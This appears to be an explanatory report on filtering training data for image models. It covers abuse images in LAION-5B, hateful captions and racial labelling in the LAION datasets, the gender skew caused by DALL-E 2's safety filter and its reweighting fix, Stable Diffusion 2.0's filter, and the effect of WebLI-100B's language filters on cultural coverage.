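LAION took down LAION-5B and an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, on December 19, 2023, saying it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content", as Fortune (2023) reported. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. 404 Media found public chat messages from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their data contained illegal images.

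Thiel criticised LAION's original filter for using keywords such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to learn. He thought that LAION could have caught all known images during collection if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION (2024) did consult one for the cleaned version, and compared hash lists with hashes of its own images. It had computed those hashes in early 2023 to stop people from swapping the picture behind a link, so it did not need to open any links.

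| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

Of the 2,236 links that LAION removed, the two child-protection organisations' lists matched at most 1,147. At least 1,089, nearly half, therefore came only from Stanford's much shorter list, though some of the images Stanford suspected may not have been illegal. LAION sensibly recommends that other developers obtain lists from these organisations, but in this case those lists alone would have missed these links.

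LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says this figure refutes estimates of many thousands. The bound holds only for files on these lists. LAION matched cryptographic hashes, which miss a known image if someone has re-saved it in a slightly different form. Stanford's 3,114 hashes are close in number to its 3,226 suspected instances. If the hashes come from the same images as those instances, exact matching recovered only a little over half of them.

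Publishing a corrected dataset was risky because anyone could compare it with the original to find the removed links to abuse images. LAION obscured those links by removing tens of millions of others at the same time. On August 30, 2024, it released two versions of Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. The research version leaves out 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 for sexual content and had suspicious keywords in their captions. The "research-safe" version leaves out 176 million, including most other pornography. LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

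The research version therefore dropped about 29,000 pairs for every known link to suspected abuse. The extra removals probably caught some unlisted abuse images and made the known ones harder to identify. They shrank the dataset by only about 1%, but LAION did not report which legitimate subjects they affected.

### Hateful captions in the smaller and larger datasets

Racist and misogynistic content is mostly legal and far more common than illegal images, so a search for illegal images does not measure it. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They scored the captions with pysentimiento, a free text-analysis tool, and counted each caption that the tool gave a probability above 50% of being hateful, targeted at a person or group, or aggressive.

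The share of such captions was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a relative rise of about 15%. The published figure of 12% is a cautious estimate, calculated from the top of the first share's margin of error and the bottom of the second's. The larger dataset is more than five times the size, so it contains about 8 million of these captions, compared with 1.2 million in the smaller one.

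The two datasets differed in filtering as well as size. LAION required a CLIP score of 0.30 for LAION-400M but only 0.28 for the larger set, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the looser filtering may have let in worse captions. LAION published the score of every pair, so a recount using only pairs above 0.30 would help separate the effect of filtering from that of size.

The tool may also make mistakes, and nobody had tested it on different varieties of English or on particular topics. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others ordinary political argument. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless captions, two-thirds of its flags in the smaller dataset would be errors, and a modest change in subject matter could produce the rise.

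*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels that entire dataset and covers images as well as text. It points out that Birhane's team looked only at the captions in a sample. The sample is large enough that its size matters little, but leaving out the images is a more serious limitation because an insulting picture can have a neutral caption.

Some of the worst captions the study found, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. In LAION-2B-en, 6.25% of captions were probably hateful where LAION's classifier had flagged the image as sexual, compared with 0.24% where it had not. Dropping the flagged images would remove some hateful text, but much would remain because most images are unflagged. A developer who wants to remove both sexual images and hateful captions has to filter both images and text.

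### Racial labels in models trained on each dataset

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested what models learned from the two datasets. They used 14 published CLIP-type models and 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people photographed have neutral expressions, wear the same grey T-shirt and reported their own race and gender. Each model matched each face to one of eight captions: "a photo of" a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. OpenAI had used the last seven in its tests of CLIP, and Birhane's team added the first.

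If $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between a face and caption $j$, the model's probability for that caption is:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{100\,c_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{100\,c_k}}$$

Because of the factor of 100, a caption whose similarity is only 0.02 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the probability. A slight shift during training can therefore change the label for a large share of the faces.

The table gives the percentage of men whom each of three models labelled "criminal". The figures for the largest model come from an earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023).

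| Model | Parameters | Group | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | Black men | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | Latino men | 98.1 | 51.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | Black men | 89.0 | 49.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | Latino men | 84.1 | 38.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | Black men | 14.0 | 77.4 |

For Latino men, the 2024 paper reports a rise of 69 points in the largest model. More data made the labelling much worse in that model but better in the two smaller ones, which had started from an appalling level. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the effect of more data depends on model size. They may be right, but the evidence for larger models comes from a single architecture with one training run on each dataset, and another run might have given quite different figures. The run on 2 billion pairs was also longer,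 at about 32 billion examples including repeats, against about 13 billion. OpenAI's own model of the same design, trained on 400 million private pairs, labelled 20.4% of Black men as criminals.

The forced choice also exaggerates the absolute rates. Seven of the eight captions are insulting, and few people would write "a photo of a human being" under a portrait. A model may also associate faces against a plain white background with police photographs. But the background is the same for everyone, so it cannot explain the gaps between groups. The ViT-B/16 model trained on 2 billion pairs labelled 49.5% of Black men as criminals, compared with 26.9% of white men.

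The choice of fairness test depends on the task. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, distinguish labels that most people would agree on from subjective ones. For subjective labels, they argue, a model should treat groups equally, because there is no agreed answer to reproduce. "Criminal" is an extreme case, since nobody can see from a face whether someone has committed a crime. Ali and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on LAION-400M. They found that a mathematical correction to the finished model's vectors reduced differences between groups in most tasks with little loss of accuracy, though no single correction worked best for every task.

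The LAION results are good evidence that a larger web dataset will not reliably make a model fairer, and Google researchers later found the same with up to 100 billion image-text pairs. The LAION results are much weaker evidence that more data generally makes bias worse.

### Models and screening tools since the withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset has no effect on models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. He estimated that there were probably thousands of these models. People had trained many of them further to produce explicit images. He also knew of at least five recent cases in which someone had apparently used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

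Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, had removed the model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by early September 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal made the official copy harder to find but did not affect the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had built from it.

Old copies of the dataset are easier to fix. LAION urged everyone who still had one to compare it with Re-LAION and delete whatever was missing from the new version. It also proposed a shared initiative to give dataset builders access to hash lists. In 2026, safety researchers were still calling for shared filters to keep abuse images out of training data. The technology for recognising known images is older than any of these models, and the main obstacle was getting developers to adopt common standards.

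Thiel suspects that the private datasets behind commercial image generators have similar problems to varying degrees. Outsiders found the abuse images in LAION-5B only because LAION had published its list, and he wants companies to open their training data to audits too. The companies can at least check prompts and outputs on their own servers, which nobody can do once a model runs on someone else's computer.

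LAION has moved on to audio and video. Its *News & releases* page announces a large audio collection and a video dataset of 13 million hours, which would take one person almost 1,500 years to watch without a break.

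## DALL-E 2: a safety filter that changed who appeared in the pictures

DALL-E 2 is an image generator that OpenAI released in April 2022 and kept on its own servers. It learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI deleted sexual and violent images before training, whereas LAION only tagged most such images. In a 2022 post on these precautions, OpenAI reported that its filter had removed more pictures of women than of men, and that a model trained on the remaining images sometimes drew fewer women. The company then found a way to correct most of the imbalance.

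### How OpenAI built the filter

OpenAI defined what counted as a violent or sexual image, gathered a few hundred examples that did and did not fit, and trained classifiers on them. A few hundred examples cannot cover the variety of images on the internet, so the company used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which images people label next.

To find false positives, OpenAI lowered the classifier's threshold until it flagged nearly every harmful image along with many harmless ones, then asked people to label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and training on them with the correct labels taught the classifier not to flag similar ones. This method also exposed the labellers to fewer disturbing images.

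This method cannot find harmful images that the classifier misses, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the rest. It then searched the unlabelled collection for the pictures most similar to the harmful images these versions tended to miss, and had people label them. The computation took minutes, so the team could repeat the process many times.

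For the final pass, OpenAI set a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that developers can always teach a model something new later, but making it forget is much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, or at least 10 million images, most of which did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

### The missing women

OpenAI tested the filter on GLIDE, an earlier image generator, by training one copy on the full data and another, with the same settings, on the filtered data. When asked for explicit or violent imagery, the filtered model generally produced less of it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew almost only men.

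The filter examined only images, so OpenAI could use the captions as an independent measure of what the filter had removed. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent.

If the two words were equally common before filtering, these losses would reduce women's share only from 50% to 47.8%. That seems too little to make nearly every CEO a man. The filter may have removed particular kinds of pictures of women, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance. OpenAI gave no counts for the CEO pictures, so the size of the filter's effect on the model is much less certain than the size of its effect on the data.

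OpenAI suggested that the internet may contain more sexualised pictures of women, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. It did not measure how much each contributed, but other researchers have found bias in similar classifiers. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three such classifiers on pictures that were supposed to be harmless. In a set collected automatically from the web, LAION's classifier flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. Some of those pictures may have been mildly sexual, but in a set of mostly everyday scenes it still flagged 5.1% of the pictures of women and 0.8% of those of men. The other two classifiers also flagged women more often, though by smaller margins. LAION's classifier seemed to respond mainly to women's faces, in one case ignoring a man who was showing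 much more skin than the woman beside him.

### How reweighting works

OpenAI's remedy was to make the surviving pictures of women count for more in training. Let $p_u(x)$ be the share of images of kind $x$ in the unfiltered data, $p_f(x)$ their share in the filtered data, and $\ell(x)$ the model's loss on them. If training multiplies each loss by $w(x) = p_u(x)/p_f(x)$, the average over the filtered data becomes the average over the original data:

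$$\sum_x p_f(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_u(x)\,\ell(x)$$

Nobody can list every kind of image and count it, so OpenAI estimated the ratio with another classifier. It drew equal numbers of images from the two datasets and trained the classifier to guess which dataset each one came from. By Bayes' rule, the ideal guess is:

$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x) = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)}$$

The probability of "filtered" has the same denominator, with $p_f(x)$ on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the weight:

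$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 100 images, half of them of one group, and a filter removes 40% of that group's images and 10% of the rest.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 50 | 50 |
| Images after filtering | 30 | 45 |
| Share after filtering | 40% | 60% |
| P(unfiltered given x) | 0.556 | 0.455 |
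| Weight | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. Each remaining image makes up 1/100 of the unfiltered data and 1/75 of the filtered data, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all 75 remaining images the same weight, 0.75, and correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could detect that a broad category had become rarer, but it could not predict which individual images the filter would remove.

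When OpenAI trained its filtered model further with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples of bias the team had found. In the weighted captions, the drop in the frequency of "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, while "man" went from a 6% drop to a 1% increase. OpenAI's post lists the two words in the wrong order here, but The Decoder also matches the figures this way.

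The correction only restored the original balance, and with that balance the model already drew more male CEOs than female ones. It also cannot bring back the variety that the filter removed. If the filter had deleted most pictures of women swimming, giving more weight to pictures of women in offices would restore the share of women without replacing the missing swimming pictures.

Weighting fails when a filter leaves no examples of something, because there is no image to weight and the formula divides by $p_f(x)$, which is zero. OpenAI had earlier trained a version of GLIDE on data without people. Its developers could not get it to draw people, even in harmless scenes, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

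Having very few pictures left is almost as bad as having none. If 10 of 10,000 pictures remain, each needs a weight of nearly 1,000, which has much the same effect as showing the model 1,000 copies of it. OpenAI found that repetition leads models to reproduce their training images. In a test with 50,000 prompts, an earlier model copied a few hundred images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the data. Removing near-duplicates cut almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the safety filter. When OpenAI repeated the test with a model trained on the reduced dataset, it found no copying, and people slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

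Removing one subject from the training data can also change how a model draws others. Creţu and colleagues trained models on data after filtering out pictures of children. When asked for "mother", these models drew older women, probably because the filter had removed many pictures of young mothers with their children. A standard measure of image quality barely changed. The researchers expect larger datasets to help filtered models draw related subjects, but not to remove the bias that comes from filtering some kinds of picture more than others.

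### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the complaints

Stability AI released version 2.0 of the open-weight Stable Diffusion in November 2022. For this version, unlike the first ones, it removed training images that LAION's classifier scored as sexual. The cutoff was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is described as conservative in the model card reproduced by Microsoft. Leu and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.7 in their audit. If both used the same classifier, as seems likely, Stability AI's lower cutoff would have flagged at least as many harmless pictures of women as Leu and colleagues found.

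Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 produced better buildings and landscapes than before, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Stability AI then made version 2.1 by loosening the filter to reduce false positives and training the model further on the larger selection. The new filter still removed adult content.

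Users also complained about problems that the filter did not cause. Version 2.0 was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating named artists, which Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed to the way the new model encoded text (Fortune, 2022). Some users objected to the filtering itself. A moderator of a community for explicit AI images argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that users could retrain the model on explicit images themselves, and that no critic had explained why a released model should contain both explicit content and pictures of children.

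Few users seem to have followed his suggestion. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted the retrained versions of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site for sharing models. The last column below is calculated from their two figures.

| Base model | Versions tagged as explicit | Explicit versions per other version | Other versions, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
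| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues treat this as a success for filtering, but allow that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may have contributed. Between 1.x and 2.x, the number of explicit versions fell by a factor of about 200. But other versions fell by a factor of about 80, so most of the drop came from people avoiding 2.x altogether. The filter may be partly responsible for that too, since it made the model worse at drawing people and drove away users who wanted explicit pictures. Those users could still turn to an older model without these limits.

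Controlled experiments give better evidence of what filtering does to a model. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets that differed in their share of unsafe images, mostly using AI-generated pictures. They then tested the resulting models with 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them attempts to get unsafe images.

| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images produced |
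|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering the training data reduced the share of unsafe pictures, but most of the problem remained even with the cleanest data. After every image flagged by any of four safety classifiers was removed, 13.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe, probably because the model could combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data.

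Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering caused no measurable loss of image quality. But they measured averages, which Creţu and colleagues' results suggest can miss a change in who appears in the images. *No Safe Dose* is therefore weak evidence that filtering avoids the side effect OpenAI found.

Later training can undo some of the benefit of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Someone who wants explicit images can choose fine-tuning data for that purpose. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection against this, while Kamachee and colleagues value the extra effort that filtering demands of such users. Both views fit the evidence, because retraining takes some skill and time, but one person can do it and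 share the result with others.

### What developers disclose

Stability AI did not disclose enough about SDXL's training data to show whether it filtered out explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues suspect, from the large number of explicit versions people made of the model, that the company went back to including such images. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that SDXL itself produced fewer unsafe images than versions 1.5 and 2.1.

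OpenAI reported in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it had relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women. By default, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, a bias OpenAI described as similar to DALL-E 2's. To counter this, OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' prompts.

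OpenAI now publishes less about its training data. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers in a few general sentences, but does not give the share of data removed or the effect on who appears in the pictures. It gives much more detail on the checks that run when someone uses the model, and reports that 1.09% of deliberately difficult prompts led to an unsafe image that the checks failed to stop.

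Without such figures, outsiders cannot trace a bias to its source. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that women made up 82% of the doctors and surgeons DALL-E drew and 73% of the pilots. An earlier test of DALL-E 3 by other researchers found that women made up only 29.7% of medical professionals. The filter, the weights, the rewriting of prompts and the wording of the tests could each explain part of the difference.

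Developers of open-weight video generators disclose even less. Kamachee and colleagues checked English-language reports on ten popular models and found that only the report on Alibaba's Wan mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, and it did so in a single sentence. The developers of another model, CogVideoX, said by email that they had done some filtering but gave no details.

*MONET* (2026), which describes an open dataset for training image generators, shows that fuller disclosure is possible. Its developers removed 1.29 million images that were missing from the cleaned version of LAION's data, then another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers had flagged, leaving 118.6 million. They acknowledge that removing images flagged by only one classifier means accepting more false positives. They could check whether these false positives are mostly images of women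 by counting words in the captions before and after filtering, as OpenAI did in 2022 for hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes.

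## WebLI-100B: what caption and language filters do to cultural coverage

WebLI-100B is a private Google dataset of 100 billion images from the public web, each paired with text from its page. Google DeepMind researchers built it to test what a model gains from ten times as much data as the largest earlier image datasets. The usual filters for models like CLIP are meant to improve data quality, whereas OpenAI's filter for DALL-E 2 was meant for safety. One common filter keeps only images with English captions, and another keeps only images that closely match their captions. Both filters raise scores on the standard tests, which use mostly Western pictures, but they make models worse at recognising landmarks outside the West and at telling where a photograph comes from.

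### How the encoders learn and what the filters keep

A CLIP-type model turns pictures into lists of numbers with its image encoder and captions with its text encoder. SigLIP, Google's version, learns by answering yes-or-no questions about whether an image and a caption belong together. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and asks the question for every combination of image and caption. A batch of 32,000 pairs gives 32,000 correct combinations and about a billion wrong ones. The loss is:

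$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j-b)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list for image $i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the list for caption $j$, both scaled to unit length. The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the image and caption come from the same pair and −1 if they don't. Training adjusts $t$ and $b$ along with the encoders. To classify a photograph, a user writes the name of each class as a caption and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

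CLIP, SigLIP and many similar models learned from English captions only. English accounts for about 35% of WebLI-100B, so an English-only filter would discard nearly two-thirds of it. The other common filter, the kind LAION used, is based on CLIP scores. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a standard version that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that a trained CLIP model scores highest. Filtering is useful because raw web data contains mismatched captions, boilerplate, spam and duplicates, among other faults listed in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). But if CLIP's training data included few examples of a dish or a style of building, CLIP may give a correct caption for it a low score. A model trained on the filtered data then has even fewer examples to learn from.

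### What English-only training costs

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) say their paper *No Filter* is the first to study how filtering image-text pairs affects what these models learn about different cultures. They trained SigLIP on three versions of an earlier WebLI dataset: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and the same pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples and repeated each run three times. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

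| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects, 63 countries) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Google Landmarks (84 countries) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE (everyday objects, six world regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

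A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would choose the English-only model, but that model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. It also did worst on pictures from poor homes. On Dollar Street, a dataset that records each household's monthly income, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes below $200 and 62.4% in those above $1,998. Training on the translated global data cut this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

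Without translated captions, training on global data barely improved recognition of household objects. That test uses English class names, so a model that had learned an object under its Turkish name could still fail. Pouget and colleagues therefore also tested the image encoder alone. They fitted a linear classifier to the encoder's outputs for a few photographs from each country, then used it to predict which country other photographs came from. With up to 25 GeoDE photographs per country, accuracy was 23.2% for the English-only model, 37.1% for the model trained on all languages and 36.5% for the one trained on translated captions. The encoder had clearly learned from the global images, whether or not their captions were translated.

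A test can cover many languages and still miss this difference. Crossmodal-3600 has 3,600 pictures with captions in 36 languages. When Pouget and colleagues tested the three kinds of model on it using English captions or translations into English, all three did about equally well. They found that tourists had probably taken most of the pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world showed cars.

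Developers can avoid much of the trade-off by mixing the data. A model trained on five parts English data to one part translated global data scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only model. It scored 46.4% on landmarks, 2.6 points higher than the English-only model. Training on global data first and English data afterwards gave similar results.

Pouget and colleagues also concluded that a model that starts on English data stays behind on cultural tests even after later training on global data, but their landmark results don't fully support this. A model that switched to global data for the last third of its training scored 49.2% on landmarks, about the same as one trained on global data throughout. Its ImageNet score fell to 68.4%, so it had lost the advantage of its English start. On these two tests, the data used last seems to have mattered most.

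### From 1 billion pairs to 100 billion

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether more data helps by itself. They removed harmful images and personal information from WebLI-100B but applied no quality or language filter. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs and trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each sample and on the full set. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, so it went through the 1-billion sample 100 times, the 10-billion sample ten times, or the full set once. This kept computation the same for each model size while the number of different pairs changed.

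The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in percent.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Recognising landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Recognising objects in Dollar Street | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
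| Finding the Telugu caption for an image | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the standard Western tests (p = 0.9) but a significant one on the cultural tests (p = 0.002). These p-values assume the test scores are independent, although many come from the same few models. There was also only one training run for each size and dataset, so the p-values probably overstate how certain the result is.

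Wang and colleagues' main example is the middle-sized model, which located 35.9% of Dollar Street photographs after training on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% after training on 100 billion. But the same model had reached 36.4% with 1 billion, so the 10-billion run may have been a poor one. The largest model's steady rise is better evidence.

Most of the cultural gain was in identifying where photographs were taken. Averaged over the three model sizes, the tenfold increase from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs added 3.6 points on the location tests but only 0.5 on recognising objects and landmarks, hardly more than the 0.3 it added on the Western tests. A model can use vegetation or building styles to guess a country without being able to name what is in the picture, such as a cooking pot in a Kenyan kitchen.

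The team also used the middle-sized encoders as the visual part of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. They found no consistent benefit from more data in these tests, few of which concerned culture.

The gains for rare languages are easier to explain. Telugu makes up about 0.036% of the data, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest sample, 3.6 million in the middle one and 36 million in the full set. All the models trained on about 36 million Telugu examples, but in the smallest sample these were the same 360,000 pairs repeated 100 times. The largest model learned almost no Telugu from them. Maori makes up about 0.001% of the data, so even the full set has only around a million pairs, and the largest model found the right Maori caption for less than 1% of images.

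### What the quality filters removed

Wang and colleagues then trained the middle-sized model on three selections of 5 billion pairs. The first was a random sample of English pairs. The second contained the English pairs that CLIP scored highest. For the third, they selected pairs using a classifier they had trained on the web data to recognise matching pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent after 30 billion training examples.

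| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Recognising landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Recognising objects in Dollar Street | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

Filtering with CLIP raised scores by three points on one COCO test and hardly at all on ImageNet, but lowered them by ten points on locating photographs. The team's own classifier, trained on multilingual data, lowered scores on landmarks and locations even more, so CLIP's English training may not explain the loss. The two filters have different weaknesses, however, as filtering with the classifier gave the best results on recognising household objects. The results may also depend on the threshold the team chose for the classifier.

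Training only on English pairs had already reduced accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs more than cutting the data from 100 billion pairs to 1 billion did. Among models of the same size with similar amounts of training, the one trained on all 100 billion unfiltered pairs located 40.5% of the photographs, the one trained on 1 billion unfiltered pairs located 35.9%, and the one trained on 5 billion English pairs located 27.5%. The English-only model did better on ImageNet, scoring 75.7% against 67.9% for the model trained on 1 billion unfiltered pairs.

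Pouget and colleagues had also used a model trained on global data to filter for quality, removing about 60% of the pairs. After this filtering, models trained on global data kept most of their advantage over those trained on English data, including a lead of about six points in identifying the region shown in a GeoDE photograph. But the comparison included only filtered datasets, so it doesn't show how much the filter itself lowered performance.

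### Raising seven languages to 1% each

A developer can also give rare languages more weight. Wang and colleagues raised Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu from 0.8% of the training mix in total to 1% each, and left the other 93% in its original proportions. The middle-sized model's average accuracy in matching images with captions changed as follows:

| Training data | Seven rare languages, before | After | Other languages, before | After |
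|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs | 22.9 | 28.0 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| 100 billion pairs | 25.0 | 29.9 | 54.6 | 54.3 |

For these seven languages, reweighting 10 billion pairs worked better than collecting 90 billion more. With the full dataset, reweighting lowered average accuracy on the Western tests by only 0.7 points and raised it on the cultural tests by the same amount. With the smaller datasets, it slightly lowered the cultural average, so the benefit didn't reliably extend beyond language.

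As with OpenAI's weights for DALL-E 2, reweighting can't supply variety that the data lack. For each language to make up one percent of training, or a billion examples, the model had to go through each Hindi pair about four times and each Maori pair about a thousand times. Accuracy in finding an image from its Maori caption rose from 0.4% to only 3.8%. Quechua got no extra weight because the team's language-detection software didn't support it.

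### Accuracy gaps and stereotyped associations

A model can be unfair because it makes more mistakes about some people's lives, or because it links groups of people with particular roles. Pouget and colleagues distinguished these problems and studied only the first, while Wang and colleagues measured both.

The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs narrowed the gap between world regions on GeoDE in all three model sizes, from 5.5 points to 4.4, from 4.0 to 2.8 and from 3.0 to 2.7, but part of the narrowing in the smallest model came from lower accuracy on European pictures. The income gap on Dollar Street stayed at around 30 points, narrowing by 0.9 points in two models and widening by 0.6 in the third. The claim that scale narrows gaps therefore depends mainly on the GeoDE results.

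To test associations, the team had the models label random ImageNet pictures as "Male" or "Female". The models assigned "Male" about 85% of the time, regardless of the amount of training data. The team also tested the largest model on faces of men and women, using pairs of occupations as labels, such as nurse and doctor or secretary and manager. Its gender associations were no weaker after training on 100 billion image-text pairs than on 10 billion. The LAION comparisons had already given reason to doubt that scale alone removes such bias.

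The loss function explains much of the difference. If $p(x,y)$ is the share of pairs in which an image of kind $x$ appears with caption $y$, that combination turns up as a correct match in proportion to $p(x,y)$ and as a mismatch in proportion to $(N-1)\,p(x)\,p(y)$. The score that minimises the loss is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

$$t\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}-b=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}-\log(N-1)$$

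The first term on the right is pointwise mutual information, the measure that Dodge's team used to study which pages C4's filter removed. It depends only on proportions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 pictures captioned "doctor" show men. A random sample ten times as large will have about 10,000 such pictures, of which about 7,000 show men. The score the model is learning stays the same, and the larger sample only helps it learn that score more precisely.

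Mistakes about rare things often happen instead because the model has had too few examples to learn the right score. More data can then let the model recognise a rare type of clay stove while leaving its link between men and doctors as strong as before.

A developer who wants weaker associations has to change the proportions in the data. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) did this with filters that reduce imbalances in how often each gender appears and in which occupations appear with it. It also took 10% of its pairs from non-English pages, as Pouget and colleagues had advised. The rate at which a middle-sized model matched random pictures to "Male" fell from 85.5% to 57.3%, whereas a hundredfold increase in data had not weakened such associations. Differences in accuracy between income groups and between regions hardly changed. SigLIP 2 also differs from the original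 SigLIP in its training method, so the filters may not account for the whole drop.

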